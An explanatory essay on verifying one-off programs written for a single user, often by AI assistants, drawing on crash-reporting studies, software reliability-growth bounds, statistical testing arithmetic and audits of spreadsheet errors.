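# Verifying one-off software made for a single user

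## One-off software and how widely used programs lose their bugs

One-off software serves one person or one task. Programmers have always written some for themselves, mostly as short scripts. AI assistants can now turn a request in ordinary language into a working program, so people who have never programmed make it too, sometimes in fifteen minutes. Verifying a program means establishing that it does what its user needs. This is harder for one-off software because it lacks the thousands or millions of users who run into a popular program's mistakes and complain about them. Its one user may run it only a few times, and probably asked for it because the answer was tedious to work out by hand.

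Some of these programs run once and go in the bin, like a script that renames a folder of photographs. Others stay with the person who asked for them. Else (2026), in *Vibe anything, fast*, describes a tool of this sort: Else and his wife rent their flat from his family and need a yearly statement of operating costs, so an AI built a small program that produces the document and calculates what the couple owe or get back. Next year he means to change a few values in a settings file and run it again. Santo (2026), in *Vibe cloning all the things*, spent fifteen minutes getting a personal copy of the parts he uses of a video editor. When the developers of a swimming log began to withdraw it, Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, had the AI model Claude help build a replacement. ("Vibe coding" is the informal name for making software by describing it to an AI.)

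A program made for one person can also end up with other users. In *Software for One*, Waxman (2026) describes building an app over a week of evenings from a sleep consultant's plan for a baby, a PDF of rules about wake windows and failed naps. His wife and their nanny now work from the same live schedule, which recalculates when a nap runs short. Three adults rely on the app, and nobody outside the household has tried it.

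Nobody knows how many such programs exist. The nearest figures come from companies that sell the tools, and none of them counts one-off programs directly. Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, reports 50 million projects and about a million more each week, but Redwerk's *Vibe Coding Report 2026* (2026) points out that the total includes duplicate attempts and experiments that people abandoned within the hour. When Lovable surveyed its users, 60.5% of the 14,300 or so who answered reported earning nothing from their projects, which could equally reflect personal use or failed businesses. On another app builder, Greta.sh, about 39% of all apps have ever reached a public web address, according to Questera's *State of Vibe Coding 2026* (2026). The other 61% must include both private tools and abandoned apps, in unknown proportions. The automation company Zapier surveyed about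 800 US employees who had built or deployed tools with AI coding apps. In the version that the news outlet KRDO republished, 34% of the people shipping software this way had no formal programming background.

### Will people throw it away?

How long these programs last matters for verification, because the mistakes in a program that someone keeps have more time to come to light and to do damage. The marketing writer Seth Godin, in *Disposable software* (2026), expects temporary software to "dwarf what came before", because writing a new program is often easier than maintaining an old one. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses "instant software" for programs that an AI writes on demand. His extreme case is a user who has an AI write a spreadsheet application and deletes it after use. But he expects a mixture of this and traditional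 long-term software, with a good deal of instant software staying on networks for a long time and some of it ending up in shared libraries of tools.

Kirsch (2026), in *The Flawed Ephemeral Software Hypothesis*, argues against the idea that AI will make software in general disposable. Kirsch grants that one-off scripts, prototypes and light apps have become cheap enough to discard. The dispute is over important systems that people use repeatedly, and there he names four obstacles:

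- Real use turns up odd cases that nobody foresaw, and a freshly generated program has to meet them all over again.
- New code must still work with old data and with the other systems around it. Code that is almost right can corrupt that data without anyone noticing.
- Users come to rely on the details of an interface, and each regeneration may change them.
- Ordinary language leaves many questions of behaviour open, so as the stakes rise the description has to become more exact, until it resembles code.

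He also says he would change his mind if, for instance, most new consumer and internal business applications were generated for brief use and were reliable enough.

Schneier and Kirsch disagree less than their titles suggest, since both allow for disposable programs and expect plenty of software to persist. The examples above fit Kirsch's view better, because Else, Santo, Scheinfeldt and Waxman all kept what they made, though people seldom write blog posts about programs they quickly discard. Kirsch's point about odd cases also applies to small programs. A person who replaces their bill calculator with a new one every month loses whatever a month of use had shown about the old one.

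### Faults, failures and a bill split three ways

A small program can illustrate the terms used here. It takes a restaurant bill in whole cents and a number of people, *n*, and returns what each person should pay. The faulty version divides the total by *n* and rounds down. For a bill of 1,000 cents among three people, it returns 333 cents each, which adds up to 999, one cent short. In general, it loses the remainder of the division, which is between 0 and *n* − 1 cents. A correct version also rounds down, but then adds the leftover cents one at a time to different people's shares, giving 334, 333 and 333.

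A fault, also called a bug or defect, is a mistake in the program text, in this case rounding down without handling the remainder. A failure occurs when a fault makes the program do the wrong thing, as in the run that returned 999. Someone who always splits even totals between two people never has a failure, even though the program has a fault. Real programs can also have faults that never cause failures. Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), planted nine known bugs in MOSS, a program that detects plagiarism in code, and ran it on about 32,000 random inputs. One bug wrote past the end of its allotted memory in some runs but never caused a crash or a wrong output by itself. Another was never triggered.

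A silent failure is one that the user does not notice. A crash is hard to miss, but if a program splits a ten-dollar bill three ways and makes each share 333 cents, the shares look right, and only a person who adds them up will find the missing cent. To judge the answer wrong, that person needs a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough to check its output against. A specification for splitting the bill might require that every share is a whole number of cents, that the shares add up to the bill, and that no two shares differ by more than one cent.

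Checking an output against the specification requires what software engineers call an oracle. It can be a person with a calculator, a rule such as "the shares add up", or a second program. The MOSS experiment needed a second program because one planted bug, which mishandled comments in the code under comparison, produced only wrong output and never a crash. Liblit and colleagues therefore ran a correct copy of MOSS alongside the buggy one and marked every disagreement as a failure. The owner of a one-off program has no correct copy to run, because someone who already had one would have had no reason to ask for the program.

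### What many users do for a program

Suppose a million people use the faulty bill splitter. They enter so many different amounts and group sizes that within minutes somebody splits 1,000 cents among three people. Most users who lose a cent don't notice, but eventually one adds up the shares and writes to the maintainer, the person responsible for the program. The maintainer tries the same numbers, finds the line that rounds down, corrects it and publishes a new version. Everybody else then gets the correction, including people whose bills had been a cent short for months.

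*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, contains the best-known statement of this idea: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* states it more formally: a large enough group of testers and co-developers will characterise almost every problem quickly, and somebody will find the fix obvious. Torvalds objected to part of an earlier wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond also cites an offhand remark by the software engineer Fred Brooks that more users find more bugs, and explains that this is because each additional user stresses the program in a different way.

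Robert Glass, a writer on software engineering, called the law a fallacy because adding code reviewers beyond the first two to four helps little. The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a security fault that sat for about two years in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, even though anyone could have read the code. Both objections concern people reading a program, but a lone user mainly loses the benefit of other people running it. Heartbleed also shows that even heavy use won't expose a fault if normal use never triggers it or if nobody can see the result. Ordinary visitors sent well-formed requests, which never triggered the fault, and an attacker's malformed request could extract data without crashing anything.

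Some evidence supports the law. Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular and less popular projects within the same organisations, and found that Google's popular projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes. They take this as a sign of better detection, since Google is unlikely to accept worse code in its most popular projects. Another possible explanation is that popular projects have more people working on them. Microsoft's crash reports provide more direct evidence.

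### Crash reports from a billion machines

When a program crashes or hangs on a Windows computer, a service called Windows Error Reporting offers to send a report to Microsoft. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes ten years of running the service on about a billion machines. The service sorts the reports into "buckets", ideally one for each bug. Programmers start with the fullest buckets. If a fix already exists, the service points the user to it, as it did for 47% of crashes in the core of the operating system.

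Microsoft's programmers fixed more than 100,000 bugs in Windows Vista with tools that analyse code automatically. Crash reports from trial users then led them to over 5,000 more that the tools had missed. Some of the bugs that the crash-reporting service isolated in Windows and Office had been there for more than five years and occurred too rarely for anyone to reproduce them in a laboratory.

Widely used programs lose bugs partly because developers can compare crashes across many computers. The 2011 journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes a run of crashes in a part of Windows that records system events. Of the affected computers, 96% had a particular company's device driver installed, far more than the driver's market share, a pattern that could not have been found by examining one computer. Microsoft contacted the company, which found that its code was corrupting memory.

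In a 30-day study of the web browser MSN Explorer, Glerum and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of users encountered any error. Someone who used one copy of such a program for a month would most likely conclude that it had no bugs. In an internal trial of Office 2010, the 20 most common bugs caused between 30% and 50% of each program's reports, while the rarest bugs produced only a quarter of the reports but filled around 90% of the buckets.

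The service collects crashes, hangs, failed installations and violations of checks that programmers wrote into the code. It misses errors such as a share of 333 cents, which trigger none of these, and this limitation matters a great deal for one-off software.

### Learning from runs that succeed

Crash reports cover only failed runs, so they cannot show how those runs differed from successful ones. Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003), in *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, proposed collecting a little information from both kinds of run. Their method, cooperative bug isolation, adds many small checks to a program, such as whether a certain function returned zero. Each run performs only a random sample of the checks, to avoid slowing the program much, and sends the results to a central database. The analysis then looks for conditions that correlate with failure.

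They tried it on ccrypt, an encryption tool that crashed if the user closed the input instead of typing yes or no when asked about overwriting a file. The researchers tracked 1,710 conditions over 2,990 runs, 88 of which crashed. They discarded every condition that was never true, which left 141, and then every condition that was true in any successful run, which left two. These were that the output file already existed and that the function reading the user's reply had returned nothing, which is the case the programmer had forgotten to handle.

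The 2005 version of the method copes with several bugs at once. It scores a condition *P* by how much the chance of a crash rises when *P* is true:

Increase(*P*) = Pr(crash | *P* observed to be true) − Pr(crash | *P* observed)

"Observed" means that the run reached the check on *P* and sampled it, whether *P* was true or false. The subtraction removes conditions that merely lie on a path where the program is already bound to fail. In the five programs that Liblit and colleagues studied, 10 to 40 failing runs were enough to isolate a bug. The total number of runs needed ranged from 100 to 21,000, depending on how rare the bug was.

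Sampling makes the appetite for runs much larger. Take an event that happens in one run out of a hundred, with each check active one time in a thousand. Liblit and colleagues calculated that a 90% chance of observing the event even once requires

log(1 − 0.90) / log(1 − 1/(100 × 1,000)) ≈ 230,258 runs.

In reliability theory, a program's exposure is the total number of runs or hours of use across all its users. Sixty million owners of Microsoft Word, each opening it twice a week, produce about 230,000 runs every nineteen minutes. One person at the same pace would need about 2,200 years to produce that many. With every check switched on, the requirement drops to 230 runs, which would still take one person more than two years.

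In both sets of experiments, Liblit and colleagues ran the programs on random inputs instead of relying on a user community, although a 2004 public release was aimed at hundreds or thousands of real users. A machine can therefore generate the runs. But one bug in MOSS only produced wrong output, and telling which runs had failed required a correct copy of the program.

### The same steps with one user

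The first thing one-off software lacks is varied input, because one person enters only their own bills. If that person only ever splits even totals between two people, a fault can do no harm until a third friend comes to dinner. Else's cost statement has the same weakness, but he runs it only once a year, and the values he changes each time are the ones nobody has tried.

People are also less likely to notice bugs in one-off software, and this is probably the larger effect. Among a million users somebody adds up the shares, but a single user may not, and has no colleague with a different answer to compare. If the program ran once and is gone, so is the chance to notice the bug, although the wrong number may remain in a tax return or a payment. Even a visible failure is less informative when it is the only one. Glerum and colleagues assumed that a bucket holding exactly one report was a sorting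 mistake, because in their experience real bugs always turn up more than once, but the owner of a one-off program may only ever see one failure.

Fixing bugs, by contrast, has become easier. Glerum and colleagues call debugging one program for one user on one computer a well-understood problem, once the user has reproduced the error and reported it. The owner of a one-off program can report an error to an AI assistant and may have a new version in minutes, without waiting for a maintainer to rank the complaint against thousands of others. AI has therefore mostly sped up fixing bugs, which is the easier part of the work if Torvalds was right that finding them is harder.

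The corrected version then reaches one person. When someone else asks an assistant for a bill splitter the next day, the assistant writes a new program, and no update service carries the fix from the first program to the second. The same rounding fault can appear in any number of separate programs, and a user of each one would have to catch it independently. Sharing a program helps a little. Waxman's wife and nanny will enter naps at times that he would not, and they can tell him when the schedule looks odd, though they would still have to recognise that a nap time was wrong.

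## Theory: the reliability of a program with one user

Reliability theory uses statistics to estimate how often a system will fail. *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) considers a program that starts with *N* faults, each corrected as soon as it causes a failure. It shows that after a total exposure *T*, the program's failure rate is on average at most *N*/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718. A program run by only one person accumulates less exposure than one with many users, so its bound is higher for the same number of faults. Calculating the bound doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes a failure, which is unknown for a newly written program.

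### Where the bound comes from

Suppose a fault causes failures at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it causes none in *T* hours of use is exp(−*rT*). If it does cause one, somebody corrects it and it does no more harm. A fault can therefore cause later failures only if it has stayed hidden until then, and its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is

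*r* · exp(−*rT*)

Take ten hours of use. A fault that strikes about once an hour has only a 0.005% chance of staying hidden that long, so it adds almost nothing. A fault that strikes once in a thousand hours is almost certainly still there, but it adds only about 0.001 failures an hour because it strikes so seldom. The most harmful rate lies in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to *r* is (1 − *rT*) · exp(−*rT*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*T*, in this case once in ten hours. A fault with that rate has a 37% chance (1/*e*) of surviving, and contributes 1/(*eT*), or about 0.037 failures an hour. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so *N* faults together contribute at most

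*N* / (*eT*)

If a program has five faults and one person uses it for ten hours, the bound is 5/(10*e*), or about 0.18 failures an hour, which is one failure every five and a half hours. If 100,000 people use the same program for ten hours each, the exposure is a million hours and the bound drops to about 0.0000018 failures an hour, or one in roughly 540,000 hours. The ratio between the two results is the same for any number of faults.

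*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) showed that the formula also holds when *T* counts runs instead of hours, which suits programs that people run rarely. Else's program for the yearly statement of operating costs will take ten years to reach ten runs. If it started with five faults, its chance of failing on the next run could still be as high as 18%.

The bound limits an average over many programs, so an individual program can do worse. Most should do better, because a program only reaches the bound if all its faults have the most harmful rate. Bishop checked the bound on a program that calculates a nuclear reactor's power and determines whether to shut it down. The program had 12 known faults, and he measured how often each one caused a failure under three patterns of input. From those rates he calculated how the program would improve as testers removed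 the faults, and in all three cases its calculated failure probability stayed below the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a less pessimistic bound for programs whose fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that earlier research had suggested.

### What the bound assumes

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, list the assumptions:

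- People go on using the program in the same way, so each fault keeps its rate.
- No two faults cause the same failure, so the rates add up.
- Correcting one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged.
- Somebody notices every failure and corrects the fault at once.

Someone also has to estimate *N* in advance. Bishop and Bloomfield call this the main limitation, because it is hard to be sure the estimate is close to the real number, and the bound is invalid if testers find more than *N* faults.

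Corrections are less dependable than the list implies. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites evidence that one correction in seven is itself faulty. If each faulty correction added one new fault, someone starting with five faults would have to remove about 5.8 on average, which would barely change the bound. But the new fault may be much worse than the old one. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) points out that the harm from a bad correction has no upper limit, and that the cautious course is to treat a corrected program as a new one, counting only its use since the last change. This seems particularly sensible when an AI assistant answers a complaint by rewriting the whole program.

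Changes in use can matter more. Bishop plots the reliability of a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled electricity switch. Its reliability improves with use, drops suddenly after about a tenth of a year, and then improves again. He suggests the product may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point, so customers began to use it in ways the trial users had not.

### When nobody notices the failure

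For one-off software, the least realistic assumption is that somebody notices every failure. Bishop and Bloomfield relax it with a factor *d*, the number of failures that a fault causes before somebody corrects it. The fault then survives *T* hours with probability exp(−*rT*/*d*), and the same derivation gives a bound of

*Nd* / (*eT*)

The effective exposure is only *T*/*d*. If the user notices one wrong answer in a hundred, *d* is 100, and ten hours of use improve reliability only as much as six minutes would if the user noticed every wrong answer. The bound for five faults rises from 0.18 to 18 failures an hour. Few people run a small program 18 times an hour, so for most users the bound would hold even if every run failed.

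A large group of users can be far less attentive than a lone user and still get a smaller bound on the failure rate. If only one failure in a thousand among the 100,000 users leads to a correction, their million hours count as a thousand. The bound is then about 0.0018 failures an hour, a hundred times lower than for a lone user who notices everything.

The factor *d* also changes how much total harm a fault can do. If somebody corrects each fault after its first failure, five faults cause at most five failures over the life of the program. With *d* = 100, they can cause about 500. If nobody ever notices the fault, as may well happen with a bill splitter that loses a cent, *d* is infinite and the bound never falls, however long the program is in use.

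### Most faults rarely trouble any one user

In 1984 Ed Adams of IBM published an analysis of problem reports from nine large software products. He sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. The results, which Littlewood reproduces, imply far fewer failures for a single user than a worst-case bound does. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the class that caused failures least often, averaging 5,000 years between failures. Around nine in ten faults averaged more than 150 years.

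Adams found, in Hatton's summary, that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that people observed. In the first of the nine products, the two classes of faults that caused failures most often held 1.9% of the faults. Multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate gives those two classes about 66% of the failures. The class that caused failures least often held 34.2% of the faults and would account for less than 1% of the failures. If a program had five faults drawn from this mix, a single user would see a failure about once in 19 years.

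The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates this with Adams's data: removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years of use prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of users also matters. If a program has a million users, someone encounters a given 5,000-year fault about every two days, so the maintainer has good reason to fix it. The owner of a one-off program can safely leave the same fault alone. Some of the faults that a large user community finds would never have affected most of its members.

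However, the faults Adams studied had survived IBM's own testing, and a program that an assistant has just written may still contain faults that cause frequent failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reproduces measurements of one program at six stages of debugging, taken from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. The program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage, 11% at the second and 0.26% at the third. The next three stages reduced this only to 0.08%. Anyone who checked the answers would have found the first faults within a few runs. Once those were fixed, a person who ran such a program once a week might wait seven years for the next failure.

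### One person's inputs

How often a fault causes a failure depends on the person using the program as well as on the code. Reliability engineers describe a person's use of a program with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each possible input. Zhao sets out the simplest case, in which the program always gives the same output for the same input. The chance that it fails on its next run is then the total probability of the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer.

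The faulty bill splitter's chance of failure is zero for someone who only splits even totals between two people. It is about two in three for someone who always dines with two friends, because two totals in three leave a remainder when divided by three. If the first person starts dining in threes one evening in ten, their chance of failure rises to about 7%, even though the program hasn't changed.

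A lone user's narrow habits therefore give some protection, but only for as long as they last. Bishop worked out how much the bound has to rise when use changes. The method compares how often each stretch of code ran before the change with how often it runs afterwards, and averages the ratios, giving longer stretches more weight:

*S* = Σ (*L*ⱼ/*L*) · (*q*′ⱼ/*q*ⱼ)

*L*ⱼ/*L* is the share of the program's lines in stretch *j*, *q*ⱼ is how often that stretch used to run per use of the program, and *q*′ⱼ is how often it runs now. In Bishop's example, a program has an opening stretch and two branches, each ten lines long. At first, 99% of runs take one branch and 1% take the other. If later runs divide evenly between them, the less-used branch runs 50 times as often as before, and the bound for the whole program rises 17-fold.

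He then tried it on the reactor program, with 10,000 runs for each pattern of input. Inputs clustered around the middle of their range never reached 6 of the 140 stretches of code that could run. Switching from those inputs to ones clustered at the extremes raised the bound 346-fold, while switching to the extremes from inputs spread evenly over the whole range raised it only 1.21-fold. The calculation assumes, among other things, that faults are equally likely in every line, which Bishop concedes is debatable. The known faults in this program and in a second one, which analyses antenna arrays, still stayed within the adjusted bounds.

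For the owner of a one-off program, this suggests that years of use without failures are good evidence that the program will keep working under the same use, but very little evidence about any other use. It also suggests that a modest number of deliberately varied test runs can prepare the program for changes in a way that years of ordinary use would not.

### Programs that may have no faults at all

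A large product always has faults, so *N* is well above one, but a thirty-line script might have none. Bishop and Bloomfield treat this case as a "fractional defect", in which the program has one fault with probability *N* and otherwise has none and never fails.

They ask for the chance that a program which has already had an exposure of *T* will run for a further time *t* without failure. If it started with one fault, either the fault has already shown itself and somebody has removed it, or it is still hidden and has to stay hidden for longer. Adding the two cases gives a survival probability of

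1 − exp(−*rT*) + exp(−*r*(*T* + *t*))

This is lowest when *r* = ln(1 + *t*/*T*)/*t*. Substituting that rate, and multiplying the possible loss by the probability *N* that there is a fault at all, gives

survival ≥ 1 − *N* · *t*/(*T* + *t*) · (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*T*/*t*)

The value for *N* faults is the one-fault value raised to the power *N*. The table gives the results for future use that is 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times as long as past use. Its values come from the formula because the table in the 2002 paper has two misprints in the row for one fault (0.265 instead of 0.285, and 0.55 instead of 0.055).

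| Expected faults at the start | *t* = *T*/10 | *t* = *T* | *t* = 10*T* | *t* = 100*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 87.5% | 64.2% | 52.7% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 75.0% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Bayesian estimate | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

If a program has an expected *N* faults, its guaranteed chance of survival stays above 1 − *N*, however long it runs. With an expected 0.1 faults, for example, the chance never drops below 90%, because nine in ten such programs have no faults. If *N* is one or more, the guaranteed chance drops towards zero as future use grows. Short scripts may benefit more from a low *N* than from any amount of use. A machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies that the program meets its specification, is one way to make a fault-free program more likely.

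Bishop and Bloomfield admit that it is hard to argue convincingly for a figure like *N* = 0.1, and suggest testing as though there were one fault even when there is good reason to expect none. The floor is also less comforting for someone who asks an assistant for fifty small programs, since about five would have a fault if *N* were 0.1 for each.

Some evidence suggests that AI-written programs need not start out less reliable than human-written ones. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique and Miller (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten well-known Linux utilities, then tested the old and new versions with random input. The AI-generated programs were typically as reliable as the latest human-written ones, and often more so. But random-input testing mostly detects crashes and hangs, so it would miss a wrong result such as a share of 333 cents. Shafique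 and Miller also found that good results took careful practice and human supervision, which a person who wants a quick script is unlikely to provide.

The last row of the table comes from Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who in 1993 approached the problem without counting faults. They start from the belief that every failure rate is equally likely and update it after watching the program run for a time *T* without failing. High rates become less plausible in proportion to exp(−*rT*), and averaging over the rates that remain gives a survival probability of

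*T* / (*T* + *t*)

According to Littlewood, a system that has run for some period without failure has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure. This estimate depends on the starting belief but not on a guess about *N*. It also requires that no failures occurred during *T*, whereas the rows for one and five faults allow failures that somebody then fixed.

More recent work uses a more cautious starting belief. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a 90% chance that the program fails on fewer than one run in ten thousand. The method then finds the lowest chance of future success consistent with that statement and the test results. If the assessor states nothing, this lowest chance is zero, no matter how many runs have succeeded.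 Test results therefore need some prior judgement about the program before they can support a guarantee of this sort.

### Testing in place of use

One person cannot produce a million hours of use, but a computer can run a small program many times overnight. Suppose the program has an unknown probability *p* of failing on each run, and it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

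*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If *p* were any higher than this, *n* successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. So with 95% confidence, *p* is at most about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. Littlewood likewise gives about 4,600 successful runs as the number needed for 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a thousand runs, and 46,000 for once in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

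Ten successful runs, about as many as the owner of a one-off program might do by hand, are consistent with a failure probability as high as 26%. But suppose the owner expects to use the program 100 times, and each run takes 0.1 seconds. The computer can do 100,000 test runs in a little under three hours. If none of them fails, *p* is at most about 0.00003, and the chance of any failure in the 100 real uses is under 0.3%. The Bayesian estimate is similar, with a 100,000/100,100 chance of no failures, or a 0.1% chance of at least one.

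This result is far more encouraging than the one Butler and Finelli are known for. They wrote about software that controls aircraft and reactors, which typically must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If such software processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a mission, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. They calculated that the expected test time would be 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, and concluded that nobody can establish reliability at this level by testing.

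Their formula for the expected test time explains why the small program is so much easier:

test time ≈ *R* · *K* · *t* / *P*

*R* is the time one test takes, *K* · *t* is the number of inputs the program will have to handle in use, and *P* is the acceptable chance of failure. The owner in the example expects 100 inputs instead of 360,000, and accepts a 0.3% chance of failure instead of one in a billion. Butler and Finelli noted that rarely used programs are different. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion requirement is 16 days. They set this case aside because such programs don't control anything in real time, but much one-off software fits it. The user of a rarely run program finds few of its faults, but the program also has few chances to fail, and a practical amount of testing can cover those chances.

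The 3/*n* rule applies only if the program doesn't change. If one of the 100,000 runs fails and the assistant changes the code, the count goes back to zero. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately uses difficult and suspicious inputs, from testing to measure reliability, which has to resemble real use. For a small program, it makes sense to test for faults until no more turn up, and then run the three-hour reliability test without changing the code.

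### Which inputs, and who checks the answers

The runs have to be independent draws from the inputs that the user will enter. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, running the same 50 bills 2,000 times each gives no more information than running each bill once, even though it makes 100,000 runs. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier results in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the reliability that an assessor could claim.

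A mismatch between test inputs and real ones can invalidate the calculation. Suppose one in a hundred of the user's inputs is of a kind the tests never include, such as a dinner for three when every test bill has two diners. The user then has a 63% chance of entering at least one such input in 100 uses, and the tests give no assurance that the program will handle it correctly. The remaining 0.3% hardly matters by comparison. Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, describes an experiment in which changing the random seed altered the number of faults found by at most 10 to 20%, while changing the distribution of the inputs had a significantly larger effect.

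A fixed set of tests is weaker still. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an audit of the five highest-ranked entries in a programming competition for fast QR routines, which break a matrix down into simpler ones. All five had passed all the competition's checks but failed on new inputs. Someone new to QR had built the fifth-ranked entry with AI coding agents in about two weeks, and it failed in all ten families of matrices that the auditors tried.

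Sometimes a computer can test every possible input. A program that splits a restaurant bill of up to 1,000 dollars, counted to the cent, among two to ten people has 900,000 possible inputs. At 0.1 seconds each, testing them all takes 25 hours, and the tester doesn't need to know which bills the user is likely to enter.

Even an exhaustive test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need 278 hours, about seven working weeks, to check 100,000 answers. In practice the oracle has to be a rule or a second program. Property-based testing generates the inputs automatically and checks every output against such a rule.

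An oracle that misses some failures weakens the result in the same way as an inattentive user. If it catches a fraction *s* of the failures, the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*sn*), so an oracle that catches one failure in ten raises the bound from 0.3% to 3%. For some faults, *s* is zero. For example, a splitter that gave both leftover cents to the same person would divide 1,001 cents into 335, 333 and 333. These shares add up to the total, so a test that checks only the sum would never catch the fault.

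## Audits of spreadsheets and scientific scripts

People wrote programs for their own use long before AI assistants existed, mostly in spreadsheets. A workbook of linked formulas is a program, often written by someone with no training in programming. Auditors have checked such workbooks since at least 1987, so their audits are the longest record of how often software written for one person or one job is wrong. Scientists also write scripts for a single study, and two well-documented cases show how long a fault in such a script can last.

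### How many spreadsheets contain errors

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists seven audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The audits covered 367 spreadsheets and found errors in 24% of them. Of the 54 audited from 1997 onwards, 91% contained errors. Panko attributes the rise to better methods, but the auditors also differed in which errors they counted. British tax inspectors examined 273 of the spreadsheets and reported only errors large enough to require more tax, which they found in 11%. Two accountancy firms, Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, each reported errors in 91% of the spreadsheets they audited. Coopers & Lybrand audited 23 and counted results that were off by at least 5%, while KPMG audited 22 and counted "major errors".

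*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), a later summary, covers 85 spreadsheets that auditors had inspected intensively and reports errors in 94% of them. *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), a news item about research led by Pak-Lok Poon, gives the same percentage.

In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) re-examined the audits behind an earlier version of Panko's summary, which reported errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets and in an average of 5.2% of cells. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no definition of an error. The rate per cell was particularly doubtful because 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind it came from a consultancy whose auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the formulas in first drafts, which the developers then revised six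 times on average. Without these 30, the average drops to about 1.3% of cells, though the share of spreadsheets with at least one error only falls to 91%.

Powell, Lawson and Baker also reported audits of their own in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008). Twenty-five volunteers in five organisations each supplied a spreadsheet. Two researchers audited it independently, then discussed every suspicious formula with the person who had built it. Of 381 issues, 117 turned out to be errors, and nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors. Forty-seven of the errors changed no number, often because the formula pointed to a wrong cell that happened to hold the right value, so these faults had not yet caused a failure. Eleven spreadsheets had an error that altered a result, in one case by more than $100 million.

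| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax inspectors, 1992 | 273 | Errors that required more tax | 11% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Results at least 5% off | 91% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | "Major errors" | 91% |
| Powell and colleagues | 25 | Errors the developer confirmed | 64% |
| Powell and colleagues | 25 | Confirmed errors that changed a number | 44% |

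In an earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. They could not question the developers that time, so they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula as correct. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the auditors spent only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet on average and may have missed errors. This seems likely because, according to Panko, people inspecting spreadsheets in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. If the auditors also found 60%, the true rate would be between 1.3% and 3%.

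### From one formula to a whole workbook

Even a low error rate per formula makes a large workbook likely to be wrong. If each formula has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of *n* formulas is wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% error rate and 100 formulas, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table also includes 3.9%, the average Panko gives for 14 laboratory studies.

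| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A formula that someone writes once and copies down a column should count roughly once, because the copies share its mistakes.

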